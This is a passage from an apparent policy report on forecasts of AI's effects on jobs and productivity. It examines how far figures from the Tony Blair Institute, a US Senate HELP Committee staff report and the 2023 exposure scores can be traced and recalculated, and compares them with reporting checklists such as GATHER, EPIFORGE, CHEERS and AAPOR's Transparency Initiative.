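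Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast covers the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, but it doesn't define "widespread". If the 46% of firms in those adoption figures is enough, the ten years may have started in Britain, and a boost should soon appear. They haven't started if only extensive use counts.

US labour force data are similarly ambiguous. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 62% in February 2026, according to Karger and colleagues. This drop is more than a third of the decline that the economists in their study expect by 2030, but the population is ageing and the rate fluctuates anyway.

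The data can rule out an economic explosion that has already begun, but they can't yet distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from the OECD's. The low end of the OECD's range is about 0.3 points a year above his estimate. That difference is smaller than the gap between the White House budget office's baseline and the other eight, so aggregate figures alone may never be enough to tell his estimate from the OECD's low end. An effect near the top of the range, 1.3 points, would be much easier to see.

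### Have the more open forecasts been more accurate?

The record on growth and jobs is too short to show whether more open forecasts are more accurate. For AI progress, more open forecasts have not been consistently more accurate so far. Company leaders, who rarely explain their forecasts in detail, came closer than the superforecasters, who answered precise questions with published scoring rules. But Todd also counts AI 2027, which gives many dated numbers, among the most accurate forecasts.

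Leaders of AI companies see new models months before anyone else, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do next year. It helps them much less in predicting how fast a hospital or an insurer will reorganise its work, and growth and jobs forecasts depend largely on how fast such changes happen.

Openness has been more useful for diagnosing errors once the results are known. McKinsey could trace most of its error to adoption because its model had a separate adoption rate for each use. Because Todd had written down numbers and dates, he could see that he had put too little weight on the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts improved once he corrected this. PwC will not be able to diagnose any errors in its $15.7 trillion forecast in 2030 unless it first says what result would count against it.

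## How much of the evidence in policy documents can be traced and rerun?

Governments act on forecasts long before anyone can compare them with outcomes. In its 2025 Spending Review, the UK government promised a large increase in investment in digital technology and AI for public services. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) says that this decision was informed by government estimates of up to £45 billion a year in possible savings and productivity benefits. To check a figure like this, a reader needs to know who calculated it and have enough detail to redo the calculation.

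Measuring how often this is possible would take a random sample of policy documents, like the 600 papers for which Miske and colleagues tried to get data. The nine figures in the table below are a sample chosen by hand, not a census. They show how tracing can fail, but not how often it does. They come from three documents written to influence policy. Two are by the think tank of the former British prime minister Tony Blair: the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) and the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024). The third is the US Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the committee wrote. (HELP stands for Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.)

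| Figure | Document | Where it comes from | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of UK public-sector workers' time | Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | GPT-4's estimate for each task | 1 |
| £41 billion a year off the UK public-sector wage bill | Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | Time saved and the wage bill | 2 |
| Nearly 1.5 million UK jobs lost | Tony Blair Institute, November 2024 | Time saved and the share that becomes job cuts | 2 |
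| 97 million US jobs replaced | Senate HELP Committee | GPT-4.1's rating of each task | 1 |
| 60–70% of employees' time | Senate HELP Committee | McKinsey | 1 |
| 300 million jobs worldwide | Senate HELP Committee | Goldman Sachs | 1 |
| 46% of jobs with over half of their tasks affected | Senate HELP Committee | The 2023 exposure scores | 4 |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Senate HELP Committee | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 0 |
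| Half of all US white-collar jobs | Senate HELP Committee | Jim Farley, head of Ford | 0 |

Readers can recalculate only three of the nine. Two of those three are the Blair Institute's, although journalists and academics ridiculed its method.

### The Blair Institute's £41 billion

Tony Blair presented the public-sector paper in July 2024. Its researchers estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time, and it is easy to follow how they turned this into money. They lowered the saving to a sixth by leaving out professions with severe staff shortages, such as nursing and parts of teaching, where they assumed that AI would reduce unpaid overtime instead of jobs. A sixth of the £240 billion annual wage bill is £40 billion, close to the published £41 billion. Subtracting running costs of about £4 billion from the published figure gives the net saving of £37 billion.

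Readers can use the same numbers to test how plausible the £41 billion estimate is. The shortage professions employ 2.3 million of the nearly 6 million public-sector workers. If the total excludes all their savings, and pay is roughly equal, AI would save workers in these professions about 9% of their time and other public-sector workers about 27%. The 27% is therefore the first figure to check for anyone who doubts the estimate.

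The £41 billion is also an estimate of potential value. It assumes that the government uses AI as fully as possible and then employs about a million fewer people. The Institute expects costs of £4 billion a year over the first five years and benefits of 1.8 times the costs. The benefits would therefore average roughly £7 billion a year in that period, about a sixth of the headline figure.

The time saving itself is much harder to check. The researchers considered it impractical to have experts judge every task, so they used GPT-4 in three stages:

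1. GPT-4 classified each of the 19,281 tasks in O\*NET by features that affect whether AI can do it, such as the working environment and ethical concerns.
2. The researchers used the answers to write a second prompt, which included a first judgement of whether AI could do the task.
3. GPT-4 then chose a type of AI tool for the task, estimated the time saved and judged whether the tool would be worth its cost.

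In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, the linguist Emily Bender compared this to shaking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. She also argued that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could not make its output a sound empirical basis. 80 Level's *An Absurd Report Uses ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which the researchers had acknowledged a concern that such models are a "black box" that "may or may not give reliable results". Others questioned the Institute's motives. According to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, Aaron Bastani of Novara Media pointed out that the Institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, a company that would probably profit from large public investment in AI.

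In its reply, reported in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), the Institute said it had developed its instructions on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and with studies such as Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. It said it then applied the instructions to the whole database and checked the results again. It added that Blair had told the conference that such figures have "no definitive precision".

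This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness but only partly answers the charge of unreliability. The researchers revised their instructions until GPT-4 did well on the 200 tasks, so its success on them is partly by design, and those tasks are only 1% of the total. A better test would use evidence that played no part in the revisions. The 44-page version of *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* has a comparison that may be of this kind. GPT-4's answers imply that AI saves management analysts 24.7% of their time and project management specialists 19.5%, which the Institute calls very close to the results of an experiment on similar tasks. But these are two office occupations out of more than 900, so they provide little evidence about the estimates for prison officers or paramedics.

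If GPT-4's estimates matched measured time savings in fifty varied occupations, it would hardly matter how the model had arrived at them, so Bender's objection goes too far if it means that no check could make the estimates credible. *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, a blog post about the case, raises a different problem, that experts might not do much better. One O\*NET task is to compile and analyse data on drainage and the location of structures for landscaping plans. Some form of AI probably already helps with this, and better tools would change the task itself, so it is unclear what an estimate of the time saved would refer to.

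The post also criticises the Institute for giving too little detail to replicate the findings. The later technical annex may supply some of it, but the Institute's public descriptions don't make clear whether it prompted or fine-tuned the model. Its spokesperson said it had trained the model "by prompting it with a rubric", while the November report describes fine-tuning a version of GPT-4. If the Institute only used prompting, an outsider could rerun the work with the prompts and the name of the model version. Fine-tuning normally changes the model itself, so the outsider would need the altered model.

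In the November report, the Institute applied the same method to the private sector and estimated that AI could save 23.8% of working time. The private sector has nearly 25 million workers, so this equals the work of about 6 million people. In the scenario the Institute considers most likely, firms turn a quarter of the saved time into job cuts, and nearly 1.5 million jobs are lost. A reader who expects firms to turn half of it into job cuts can double the figure to 3 million, the top of the Institute's range. The losses would come gradually and peak at about 100,000 a year around 2040, compared with the UK's normal 450,000 redundancies a year.

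A figure is harder to trace once other people repeat it. *The Agentic State* (Mordechai and O'Brien, 2026) credits the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, with an estimate that AI could unlock up to £41 billion a year in the public sector. The Blair Institute's estimate is the same sum. If both figures come from one calculation, they are only one piece of evidence.

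### The Senate staff's 97 million jobs

Fifteen months after the Blair Institute's first paper, Sanders's Senate staff used a similar method to support a very different policy. The Institute wanted the government to adopt AI quickly, while the staff wanted to protect workers from it through proposals including a 32-hour week and a tax on robots.

They asked GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 O\*NET tasks from 774 occupations by what AI and automated machines could do within ten years. There were four possible ratings:

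- no automation
- automation with a human in the loop
- partial automation
- full automation

The staff counted core tasks double and calculated a score for each occupation. They then converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people employed in 2023. The total is 97 million, or roughly six in ten US jobs.

The staff name the model but don't print the prompt or any code. Their most important omission is the rule for converting a score into lost jobs. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 employees and ten equally important tasks. GPT-4.1 rates two as impossible to automate, three as automatable with a human in the loop, three as partly automatable and two as fully automatable. If only full automation costs jobs, the occupation loses 20,000. If the four ratings count as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, it loses 50,000, and if any degree of automation counts as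 full automation, it loses 80,000. All three rules fit the staff's description, so the 97 million figure is at level 1.

The printed results look much more exact than this. In the staff's table, AI and automation replace 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, or 89% of them. One percentage point of that occupation is about 37,000 jobs, so the last four or five digits would be meaningless even if GPT-4.1's ratings were very good, though readers may take them as a sign of careful counting.

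The staff include caveats in the summary and next to the results. They write that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They describe the result as one potential future, in which corporations automate aggressively. The only caveat in the subtitle, "AI and Automation Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade", is the word "could". The staff don't mention that the figure is a gross loss, and instead argue that AI could also take the new jobs that displaced workers might otherwise have found.

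In its most likely scenario, the Blair Institute expects AI to displace about 6% of private-sector workers, a tenth of the share the Senate staff estimated. Both organisations asked an OpenAI model about the same database of tasks. Their estimates differ partly because the Institute asked about current AI and the Senate staff about the next ten years, and partly because they converted tasks into job losses differently. The Institute assumed that firms would keep most workers whose time AI saves and that no nurses would lose their jobs, while the Senate staff's table shows 1,309,563 nurses losing theirs. Without the Senate staff's conversion rule, nobody can work out how much of the tenfold gap comes from each difference.

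Each organisation got a result that suited its argument. This doesn't show that either adjusted the method to get it, but the method is flexible enough that either could have done so without readers noticing. If the prompts and the conversion rule were public, a critic could at least try other prompts and rules.

Bender also objected to the Senate report in a November 2025 podcast (Hanna and Bender, 2025), where she and Hanna pointed out the irony of using ChatGPT to warn about automation. The podcast's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, describes the method as the same one they had criticised in earlier papers on how many tasks language models could do. They apply this criticism consistently, to worker advocates as well as to supporters of AI.

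### Where the Senate report's other figures come from

The Senate staff cite eight predictions about jobs by other people and organisations, alongside their own estimate. They give no reference for the predictions by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Ford's Jim Farley. Of these three, only Farley's prediction, that AI could eliminate half of all US white-collar jobs within a decade, gives a number a reader could check.

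The reference for Amodei's prediction is an article by the news site Axios. In May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The prediction is at level 0 because, as cited, it is a judgement without a calculation. The unemployment part is still easier to score than most of the forecasts with a published method, because it has a range, a deadline and an official statistic to compare it with.

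The staff write that Goldman Sachs predicted the worldwide "loss" of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, but the bank's figure was for jobs exposed to automation. A reader who follows the reference can find this error in a few minutes, even though the figure is only at level 1. The staff correctly quote McKinsey's 60 to 70% as a potential for automation.

The 46% comes from the OpenAI-led team's exposure scores and is the most open figure in the sample. The task ratings are public, and the recount by Mouchel and colleagues shows that almost all of the 46% would disappear if tasks that need further software were excluded. The staff mention that the figure depends on future developments, but readers have to look up the outside work to see how much.

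### Weaknesses that recur in public-sector estimates

Governments can also ask their own employees how much time AI saves. In a British government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, far below the 20% that the Blair Institute expects from all kinds of AI together.

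The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its own Copilot pilot, published later, did not find robust evidence that time savings made staff more productive. The two results are compatible, because people may have finished some tasks sooner but used the time in ways that did not raise their output. They may also have overestimated the time they saved.

Parker warns that people are very poor at reporting how they use their time, and that some surveys don't let them answer that AI made a task slower. Suppose half the staff in an office save ten minutes a day and the other half lose ten. The true average saving is zero. If the lowest possible answer is "no time saved", the survey average will be five minutes, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

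Parker's article summarises a briefing on AI productivity claims that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published in May 2026. Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies carried out the research. They identified several recurring weaknesses in studies of AI in public services:

- Researchers measure time or money saved without showing that services improve.
- They rarely count the lifetime costs of the technology.
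- Weak methods become standard, including self-reported time and task databases that AI rates without workers' input.
- Reports and headlines favour single, positive figures over ranges and contradictory results.
- AI companies influence what researchers study and how they present it.
- Few researchers follow up after a pilot ends.

The first weakness is especially serious in public services, because most have no market price. A company that sells the same umbrellas at lower cost has become more productive, but for a hospital or a social work team, someone has to decide what counts as output and how to measure its quality. In a small study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, social workers thought that AI transcription could give them more time with the people they help, while some managers implied that they might use the time to assign each social worker more cases. The minutes saved would be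 the same either way, but heavier caseloads could drive staff out of the profession and make the service worse.

AI companies can influence the evidence by funding studies, supplying the tools or publishing their own reports, all of which Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* mentions. Parker complains that these companies too often evaluate their own work.

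The Blair Institute's paper avoids some of these weaknesses. It includes the costs of technology, training and redundancies, and it tests different speeds of adoption. But it still estimates the main benefit by multiplying time saved by wages. The Senate staff leave out adoption costs, although high costs would slow the job losses they warn about.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that one estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds, change workforce plans for thousands of staff and lock in a choice of technology for years (Eichler, 2026, *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*). Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, describes the institute's briefing as a guide to help policymakers evaluate such claims critically. The briefing doesn't aim to single out particular studies, so a minister won't learn from it whether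 the £45 billion or any other figure is sound. Its recommendations include reporting ranges instead of single figures.

### How the 2023 exposure scores outlived their limits

Few pieces of research on AI and jobs have influenced policy as much as the OpenAI-led paper that produced the 2023 exposure scores. The Senate staff cite the scores as evidence and as a model for their own method. The Blair Institute's researchers discussed the paper as earlier work and then used a similar method. Lund and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, reported in a June 2026 post that the IMF and the OECD have cited the paper's headline findings and that proposals in the US Senate refer to them.

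Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their scores, but Lund and colleagues found in their longer study that later users often used the scores without mentioning those limits.

The scores describe the AI of early 2023. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models had improved by 26% since then on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index has no natural zero, so the percentage means little, but the models have clearly improved. Updating the scores is not simple, because newer models disagree so much when they apply the same rubric.

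The scores are also based on American jobs, so researchers elsewhere have to match O\*NET's occupations to their own country's classification, and the match is often imperfect. Humlum and Vestergaard, who studied chatbots in Danish workplaces, could examine only occupations with a clean match. Serôdio, in a study of the UK, had to assume that certain American and British occupations were equivalent. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who prepare training material for AI companies, often in poorer countries.

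The last limit is the assumption that a job is a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if this is not a valid picture of most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". For example, a nurse who notices that a patient seems unusually quiet may be doing something important that is not on any list. Lund and colleagues point out that newer models' ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work, where judgement and relationships matter a lot. They see this as early support for the concern, but it could also mean that such tasks are hard to rate from a one-sentence description.

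A British ministry that uses the scores today relies on what GPT-4 could do in 2023, on American descriptions of jobs and on someone's conversion of the scores to British occupations. The ministry may not know this, because later studies don't always cite the original paper. Lund and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Heck and colleagues on how AI may change career paths. Of the research on Lund and colleagues' map, the study cites only two later papers that used the 2023 scores, one by Manning and colleagues and one by Massenkoff and McCrory. A reader has to go back two steps to find the rubric and its caveats.

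Lund and colleagues conclude that researchers have developed better measures, but that work aimed at policymakers mostly still uses the 2023 scores. Their evidence is only suggestive, because their map of later studies is a "non-exhaustive sample" and most of what they examine is research, not legislation or government plans. It shows that the scores spread widely, but not what share of policy depends on them.

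Some newer work could change a policy decision. Frank and colleagues compared exposure measures from a decade of research and found that they were only weakly correlated, some of them negatively. No single measure predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a weighted combination of several did better, explaining about 30% of the variation in risk between occupations.

Manning and colleagues combined workers' exposure to AI with their ability to cope with losing a job, which depends on their savings, skills, age and local opportunities. They found that highly exposed workers tend to be better able to cope than others, although some groups have high exposure and few resources. If a government distributed retraining money by exposure scores alone, much of it could go to well-paid professionals with savings and good contacts, while a clerical worker in a small town with few other employers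 might get no more than they do.

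## What do reporting rules in other fields require, and do they work?

Governments also act on estimates of deaths, epidemics and public opinion that few officials could check themselves. Researchers in those fields have listed what anyone publishing such an estimate should disclose. Many of these requirements would suit AI forecasts, but many researchers ignore the requirements when nobody checks.

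### Four disclosure lists

The closest precedent is GATHER, a checklist for estimates of health across many countries or years, such as the number of deaths from malaria. Like AI forecasts, these estimates combine incomplete data from many sources with a model. A working group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote the checklist, and *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) sets out its 18 items. Authors must name their funders, give the source of each input, describe every step of the analysis with its formulas, and say how to get the code. They must also provide the inputs in a spreadsheet or similar file, not a PDF. If they can't legally share an input, they must name whoever holds it.

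Stevens and colleagues call access to code "essential" because governments use these estimates to set priorities and distribute money, but they would accept its key parts as a minimum. An estimate that met all 18 items would be at or near level 3 on the checking scale.

GATHER covers past and present health, so it lacks some items that a forecast needs. EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for epidemic forecasts, fills most of the gaps. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to state how far ahead they are looking and why, and to compare their model with a simple benchmark such as the seasonal average. For AI, the benchmark could be productivity growth continuing at its average rate of the past ten years. Published results should carry a time-stamped version number, which proves that the forecast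 came before the outcome and makes later changes visible. Pollett and colleagues also separate forecasts of what will happen from scenarios of what would happen under certain conditions, a distinction often missing from headlines about AI.

CHEERS, set out in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022), is a 28-item checklist for studies that weigh the costs of a treatment or health programme against its benefits. It requires authors to report all inputs, with their ranges and references, and to state whose costs and benefits they count. The second requirement would matter for AI too, because wages that a company no longer pays are a saving for the company but a loss for the workers. CHEERS also goes further than most rules on funding by requiring authors to describe any role the funder had in choosing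 the question, designing and carrying out the study, and reporting the results.

Polling organisations that join the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) promise to publish certain details with every public survey. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) lists 11 of them, including the sponsor, the original source of the money if different, the exact wording of the questions, and how the pollster found the respondents. If the researchers who reported that 95% of company AI pilots fail had followed this list, readers would know whom they asked and what the question was.

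The current list in AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* adds a twelfth element, on AI. Members have to disclose what they used AI for, at which steps a person checked its work, and any instructions they gave to chatbots. If software sorted the answers, they also have to disclose the decision rules. A similar rule for forecasts would have required the Senate staff to publish their prompt for GPT-4.1 and the rule that turned its ratings into 97 million lost jobs.

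| List | What it covers | Items | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATHER | Estimates of past and present health | 18 | Journals that endorse it |
| EPIFORGE | Epidemic forecasts | 19 | Journals that adopt it |
| CHEERS | Costs and benefits of health measures | 28 | Journal editors and reviewers |
| Transparency Initiative | Polls and other surveys | 12 | AAPOR, on joining and every two years |

None of the four is a test of quality. Stevens and colleagues write that a study can comply with GATHER and still be poor, and Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using CHEERS to score studies.

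### Three GATHER items applied to a GDP forecast

GATHER would have required the hypothetical consultancy to disclose much more about its $40 billion forecast, which was based on a 40% exposed share, an unpublished adoption rate and a 25% saving in a $1 trillion economy.

Item 8, on inputs, would require the consultancy to publish a spreadsheet with every number in the calculation, including the missing adoption rate of 40%. If it had bought the task ratings behind the exposed share and could not republish them, it would have to name the seller so that an outsider could try to buy them too.

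Item 13, on uncertainty, would require the consultancy to explain how it calculated its range and which sources of uncertainty the range leaves out. Suppose the analysts get a range of $25 billion to $55 billion by letting adoption vary between 25% and 55% while treating the exposed share as certain. If a different AI model had rated the tasks and put the share at 20%, the central estimate would be $20 billion, below the entire range. Item 13 would not require the analysts to try a second model, but they would have to tell readers that the range doesn't account for the choice of model.

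**Item 17 covers changes since the last estimate.** If the consultancy raised its forecast to $60 billion two years later, it would have to explain why. Suppose the analysts had switched to a newer AI model for the ratings, and this raised the exposed share from 40% to 60%. That would account for the whole increase, but a minister who didn't know about the switch might think that firms were adopting AI faster than expected.

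The three items would only make the consultancy's assumption of a 25% saving easy to find and replace. The consultancy could still assume that figure without good evidence.

GATHER can be applied to projections more readily than its official scope suggests. *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake* used it to assess studies of how climate policies affect health, many of which made projections. Most of the studies largely complied, although none mentioned GATHER.

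### Government rules and other people's figures

Governments have rules for their own analysis, but most AI forecasts come from outside government. The rules' usefulness for these forecasts therefore depends on whether they still apply when an official quotes a figure from a bank or think tank.

The main British guide to government analysis is *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025). It requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of analysis, and to check complex or risky work more thoroughly. Analysts should keep a log of their assumptions, recording who made each one and how much it affects the result. In the guide, "should" means they must comply or explain why not. Departments should publish a list of their most important models every year, but they can choose whether to publish the models. The guide therefore does more to get analysis checked inside government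 than to open it to outsiders.

A department that commissions analysis from a consultancy remains accountable for meeting these standards. If it reuses existing work, it may need to check that the method and assumptions suit the new purpose. The guide has no explicit rule for published figures that officials only quote. It covers the UK government's own estimate of £45 billion in possible savings from digital technology and AI, but a minister could cite the Blair Institute's £41 billion figure in a speech without anyone having to check it.

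The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics applies to official statistics, so it doesn't cover a consultancy's forecast. The UK Statistics Authority has published guidance on applying the code's principles of trustworthiness, quality and value to models, but the guidance is aimed at people who build and use models in government.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidelines for US federal agencies under the Information Quality Act of 2000. An agency that publishes "influential" information, meaning information with a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions, must be open enough about data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the result. The guidelines also apply to an outside party's work if the agency presents it in a way that suggests it agrees. People affected by an error can ask for a correction.

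President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, uses nearly the same definition of influential information and covers what an agency "produced or used". It includes the social sciences, so an economic forecast probably counts. Agencies must publish the data and analyses behind such information, but only what they have. If the Department of Labor cited Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in world GDP in a plan for retraining workers, it would probably have only the bank's report, which doesn't show how the bank got from 15% to 7%.

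Another clause, on communicating a model's results, would be more useful here. Under it, officials should mention the material assumptions behind the results and must be open about how likely their scenarios are. An official who quoted the Anthropic Institute's 32% would therefore have to disclose that it comes from an extreme scenario and say how likely that scenario is.

| Rule | Government's own forecast | Commissioned forecast | Forecast an official quotes |
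|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book | Covered | Covered | No explicit rule |
| Code of Practice for Statistics | Only if it is an official statistic | Only if it is an official statistic | Not directly |
| Information Quality Act guidelines | Covered if published | Covered if the agency publishes it | Covered if the agency appears to agree |
| 2025 executive order | Covered | Covered where practicable | Assumptions, and data the agency holds |

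Enforcement of the executive order is weak. Each agency's head chooses a senior appointee, usually a political one, to run the process for handling violations. Violations can be handled only through that process unless the law requires another, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. An administration that likes a forecast has little reason to pursue an official who quotes it carelessly. In a BMJ opinion piece, Goldman and Barbati-Dajches argue that the order undermines the principles it claims to uphold, and they single out the section on releasing data and models. They are concerned about political interference in science. A disclosure rule can make such interference worse if officials apply it only to findings they dislike.

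Neither American rule covers Congress, so the Senate staff could publish their 97 million without following either.

### Do researchers follow the checklists?

Reporting rules often don't work. *Models for estimating and projecting global, regional and national prevalence* reviewed 108 studies of how common asthma is and how much harm it does. Only three of the 20 studies published after the GATHER reporting guidelines followed them, and five of the 108 provided their code. Twenty is a small sample, and one disease may not be typical, but a working minimum standard should achieve much higher compliance.

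CHEERS has had similar difficulties. *Considering research waste in economic evaluations of low-dose computed tomography screening* found that six of 45 evaluations of lung cancer screening published since 2014 reported using it, though some of the others may have followed it without saying so. Husereau and colleagues report that of 50 articles that did cite the first version of CHEERS, only 42% used it appropriately (confidence interval 28% to 56%).

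Authors also tend to omit the items most needed to redo their work. *Cost effectiveness of HIV and sexual reproductive health interventions targeting sex workers* found that compliance with CHEERS items averaged 62%, but only 8% of the studies that should have described their analytical models did so properly. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that compliance with TRIPOD, a checklist for models that predict patients' outcomes, was especially low for methods and results. Compliance was also lower for machine learning than for conventional statistics, and readers sometimes couldn't tell which variables were in the final model.

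Better reporting over time doesn't necessarily mean that a checklist worked. *Methodological drivers, reporting completeness, and transferability in HPV vaccination economic evaluations* scored 33 evaluations of vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) on the 2022 version of CHEERS:

| Published | Evaluations | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 9 | 72.0% |
| 2011–2017 | 12 | 76.8% |
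| 2018–2025 | 12 | 81.6% |

The first version of CHEERS came out in 2013. Completeness rose by 4.8 points from the first period to the second and by another 4.8 from the second to the third, so reporting may have been improving regardless of the guideline. Part of the rise may also come from the scoring, because the 2022 version has new items that earlier authors had no reason to address.

The same review found average completeness of 73.0% for industry-funded studies and 81.3% for the rest. This difference is relevant to commissioned reports on AI but is weak evidence that funders cause poor disclosure. If the industry-funded studies were mostly older, the trend over time could explain much of the difference.

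EPIFORGE is newer, and epidemiologists wanted it because earlier studies often reported their forecasts incompletely. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* found that only 43% of studies fully reported the uncertainty in their estimates, even though governments needed the forecasts during an international emergency.

Promises to share data on request are unreliable. For a 2022 study, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak wrote to researchers who had said in nearly 1,800 biomedical articles that they were willing to share their data. About 7% sent the data, and most never replied. Someone who forecasts AI's economic impact and offers data "on request" should therefore get little credit until someone has asked for the data and received them.

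### Voluntary and enforced rules

Checklists seem to work better when journals endorse them. Marušić and Campbell (2016), in *Reporting guidelines in global health research*, write that reports of clinical trials are more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT, the checklist for such trials. They aren't neutral, since both are journal editors and Marušić helped to write GATHER, WHO's *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*. But they cite a separate study for this claim. Journals that endorse a checklist may also differ from others in their editors and authors, which could explain some of the difference. GATHER has less backing from journals. Its web page lists only five as endorsers, although one is The Lancet.

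A journal that endorses a reporting standard may do no more than mention it in its instructions to authors. Economics journals that require data and code have a much stronger rule, especially if they run the code before accepting a paper. Papers in these journals are easier to reproduce.

AAPOR's scheme falls between the two. Membership is voluntary and free, but two reviewers examine two of an organisation's reports before it can join, and AAPOR asks for two recent reports every two years after that. Members must also supply further details within 30 days if anyone asks. The reviews have found that some members don't fully describe which people their survey could not reach, such as those in newly built homes that are missing from a list of addresses, according to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*. A pollster filling in its own checklist could easily overlook this. AAPOR's three journals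 require the same disclosures in every manuscript, according to Amstat News' *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches*.

Some producers comply without much outside pressure. The Global Burden of Disease study, a very large set of health estimates, publishes its code and states in *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* that it follows GATHER. Large, regularly updated projects can spread the work of documentation over many editions. McKinsey and Goldman Sachs also update the same estimates every few years, so they could document them with less effort per report than a think tank that writes a single report.

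### Where the comparison with AI forecasts fails

The biggest difference is that most producers of AI forecasts don't need anyone's permission to publish. An epidemiologist who wants a paper in The Lancet has to satisfy its editors, but PwC can put a forecast on its own website. Banks are regulated, but the rules on investment research mostly exclude economic commentary.

Forecasters of AI's economic impact also have less to gain from openness. AAPOR offers pollsters a logo that distinguishes them from less open competitors, and elections regularly show whose polls were accurate. Epidemic forecasters often learn within weeks whether they were right. A consultancy that forecasts GDP in 2035 can sell its advice for years before anyone can judge the forecast.

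AI forecasters don't share a method either. Pollett and colleagues argue that a checklist has to be specific to its subfield to be useful, and the EQUATOR Network, which collects such checklists for health research, lists more than 440. Forty-six modellers and users of forecasts voted in rounds to agree on the items in EPIFORGE. A single list for AI would have to cover task chains, sums over use cases, models of the whole economy and surveys of experts. The review of lung cancer screening shows the risk of such a broad list, because CHEERS applies to every kind of economic evaluation and so doesn't require enough detail to make any particular model reproducible.

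AI forecasts also differ from health estimates in their inputs. Many inputs to a health estimate are measurements, such as death records, and an outsider who gets the data can check them for errors. The most important inputs to an AI forecast are often guesses about adoption or future savings, with no dataset behind them. A forecaster could meet every item on a checklist by publishing these guesses. Readers could then replace them, as Aghion and Bunel did with Acemoglu's, but they would have no records to check.

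Commercial interests need not keep a firm out of AAPOR's scheme, which accepts for-profit companies and lets a survey unit join without committing the rest of its organisation. A consultancy's research institute could therefore sign up now for its surveys of companies' AI use, while the parent firm kept its client work private. The scheme would not cover the institute's growth forecasts. If the institute chose not to join, it would only miss out on using a logo.

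## What should a forecast disclose at minimum, and who could require it?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed most of the parts that a checklist for AI forecasts would need. The health and polling checklists were not written with such forecasts in mind.

### What researchers have already proposed

According to Parker, the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing on AI in British public services recommends that researchers report ranges and conflicting results, measure service quality as well as time saved, use more than one method, and allow for differences between workplaces. For instance, they should check workers' own estimates of time saved against observed output, and ask workers to review projections of which tasks AI can automate. Markson says the briefing also warns that new civil service tools that automate productivity estimates are spreading the influence of single studies.

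Most of this is advice on doing better research, which a disclosure rule can't enforce. Although a ministry can't make a think tank measure the quality of social work, it can refuse to use the think tank's figure until the think tank says whether it measured quality.

Mouchel and colleagues come closer to proposing a disclosure rule. They want anyone who offers an exposure index as a basis for policy to state the choices behind it, report the headline numbers under plausible alternatives, let outsiders inspect each individual judgement, and make the index cheap enough to update routinely. Suppose a retraining programme were open to workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. Their results imply that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers would qualify under the 2023 scores, but only 0.5% under the version of the new index fitted to Claude use. An official who saw only one of these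 figures wouldn't know that the choice of index could reduce the number of eligible low-paid workers by about nine tenths.

Yin and her co-authors recommend that every study based on AI-generated exposure scores report results from several models, according to Northwestern University. In her opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, Yin adds that governments shouldn't set retraining priorities based on a single model's estimate.

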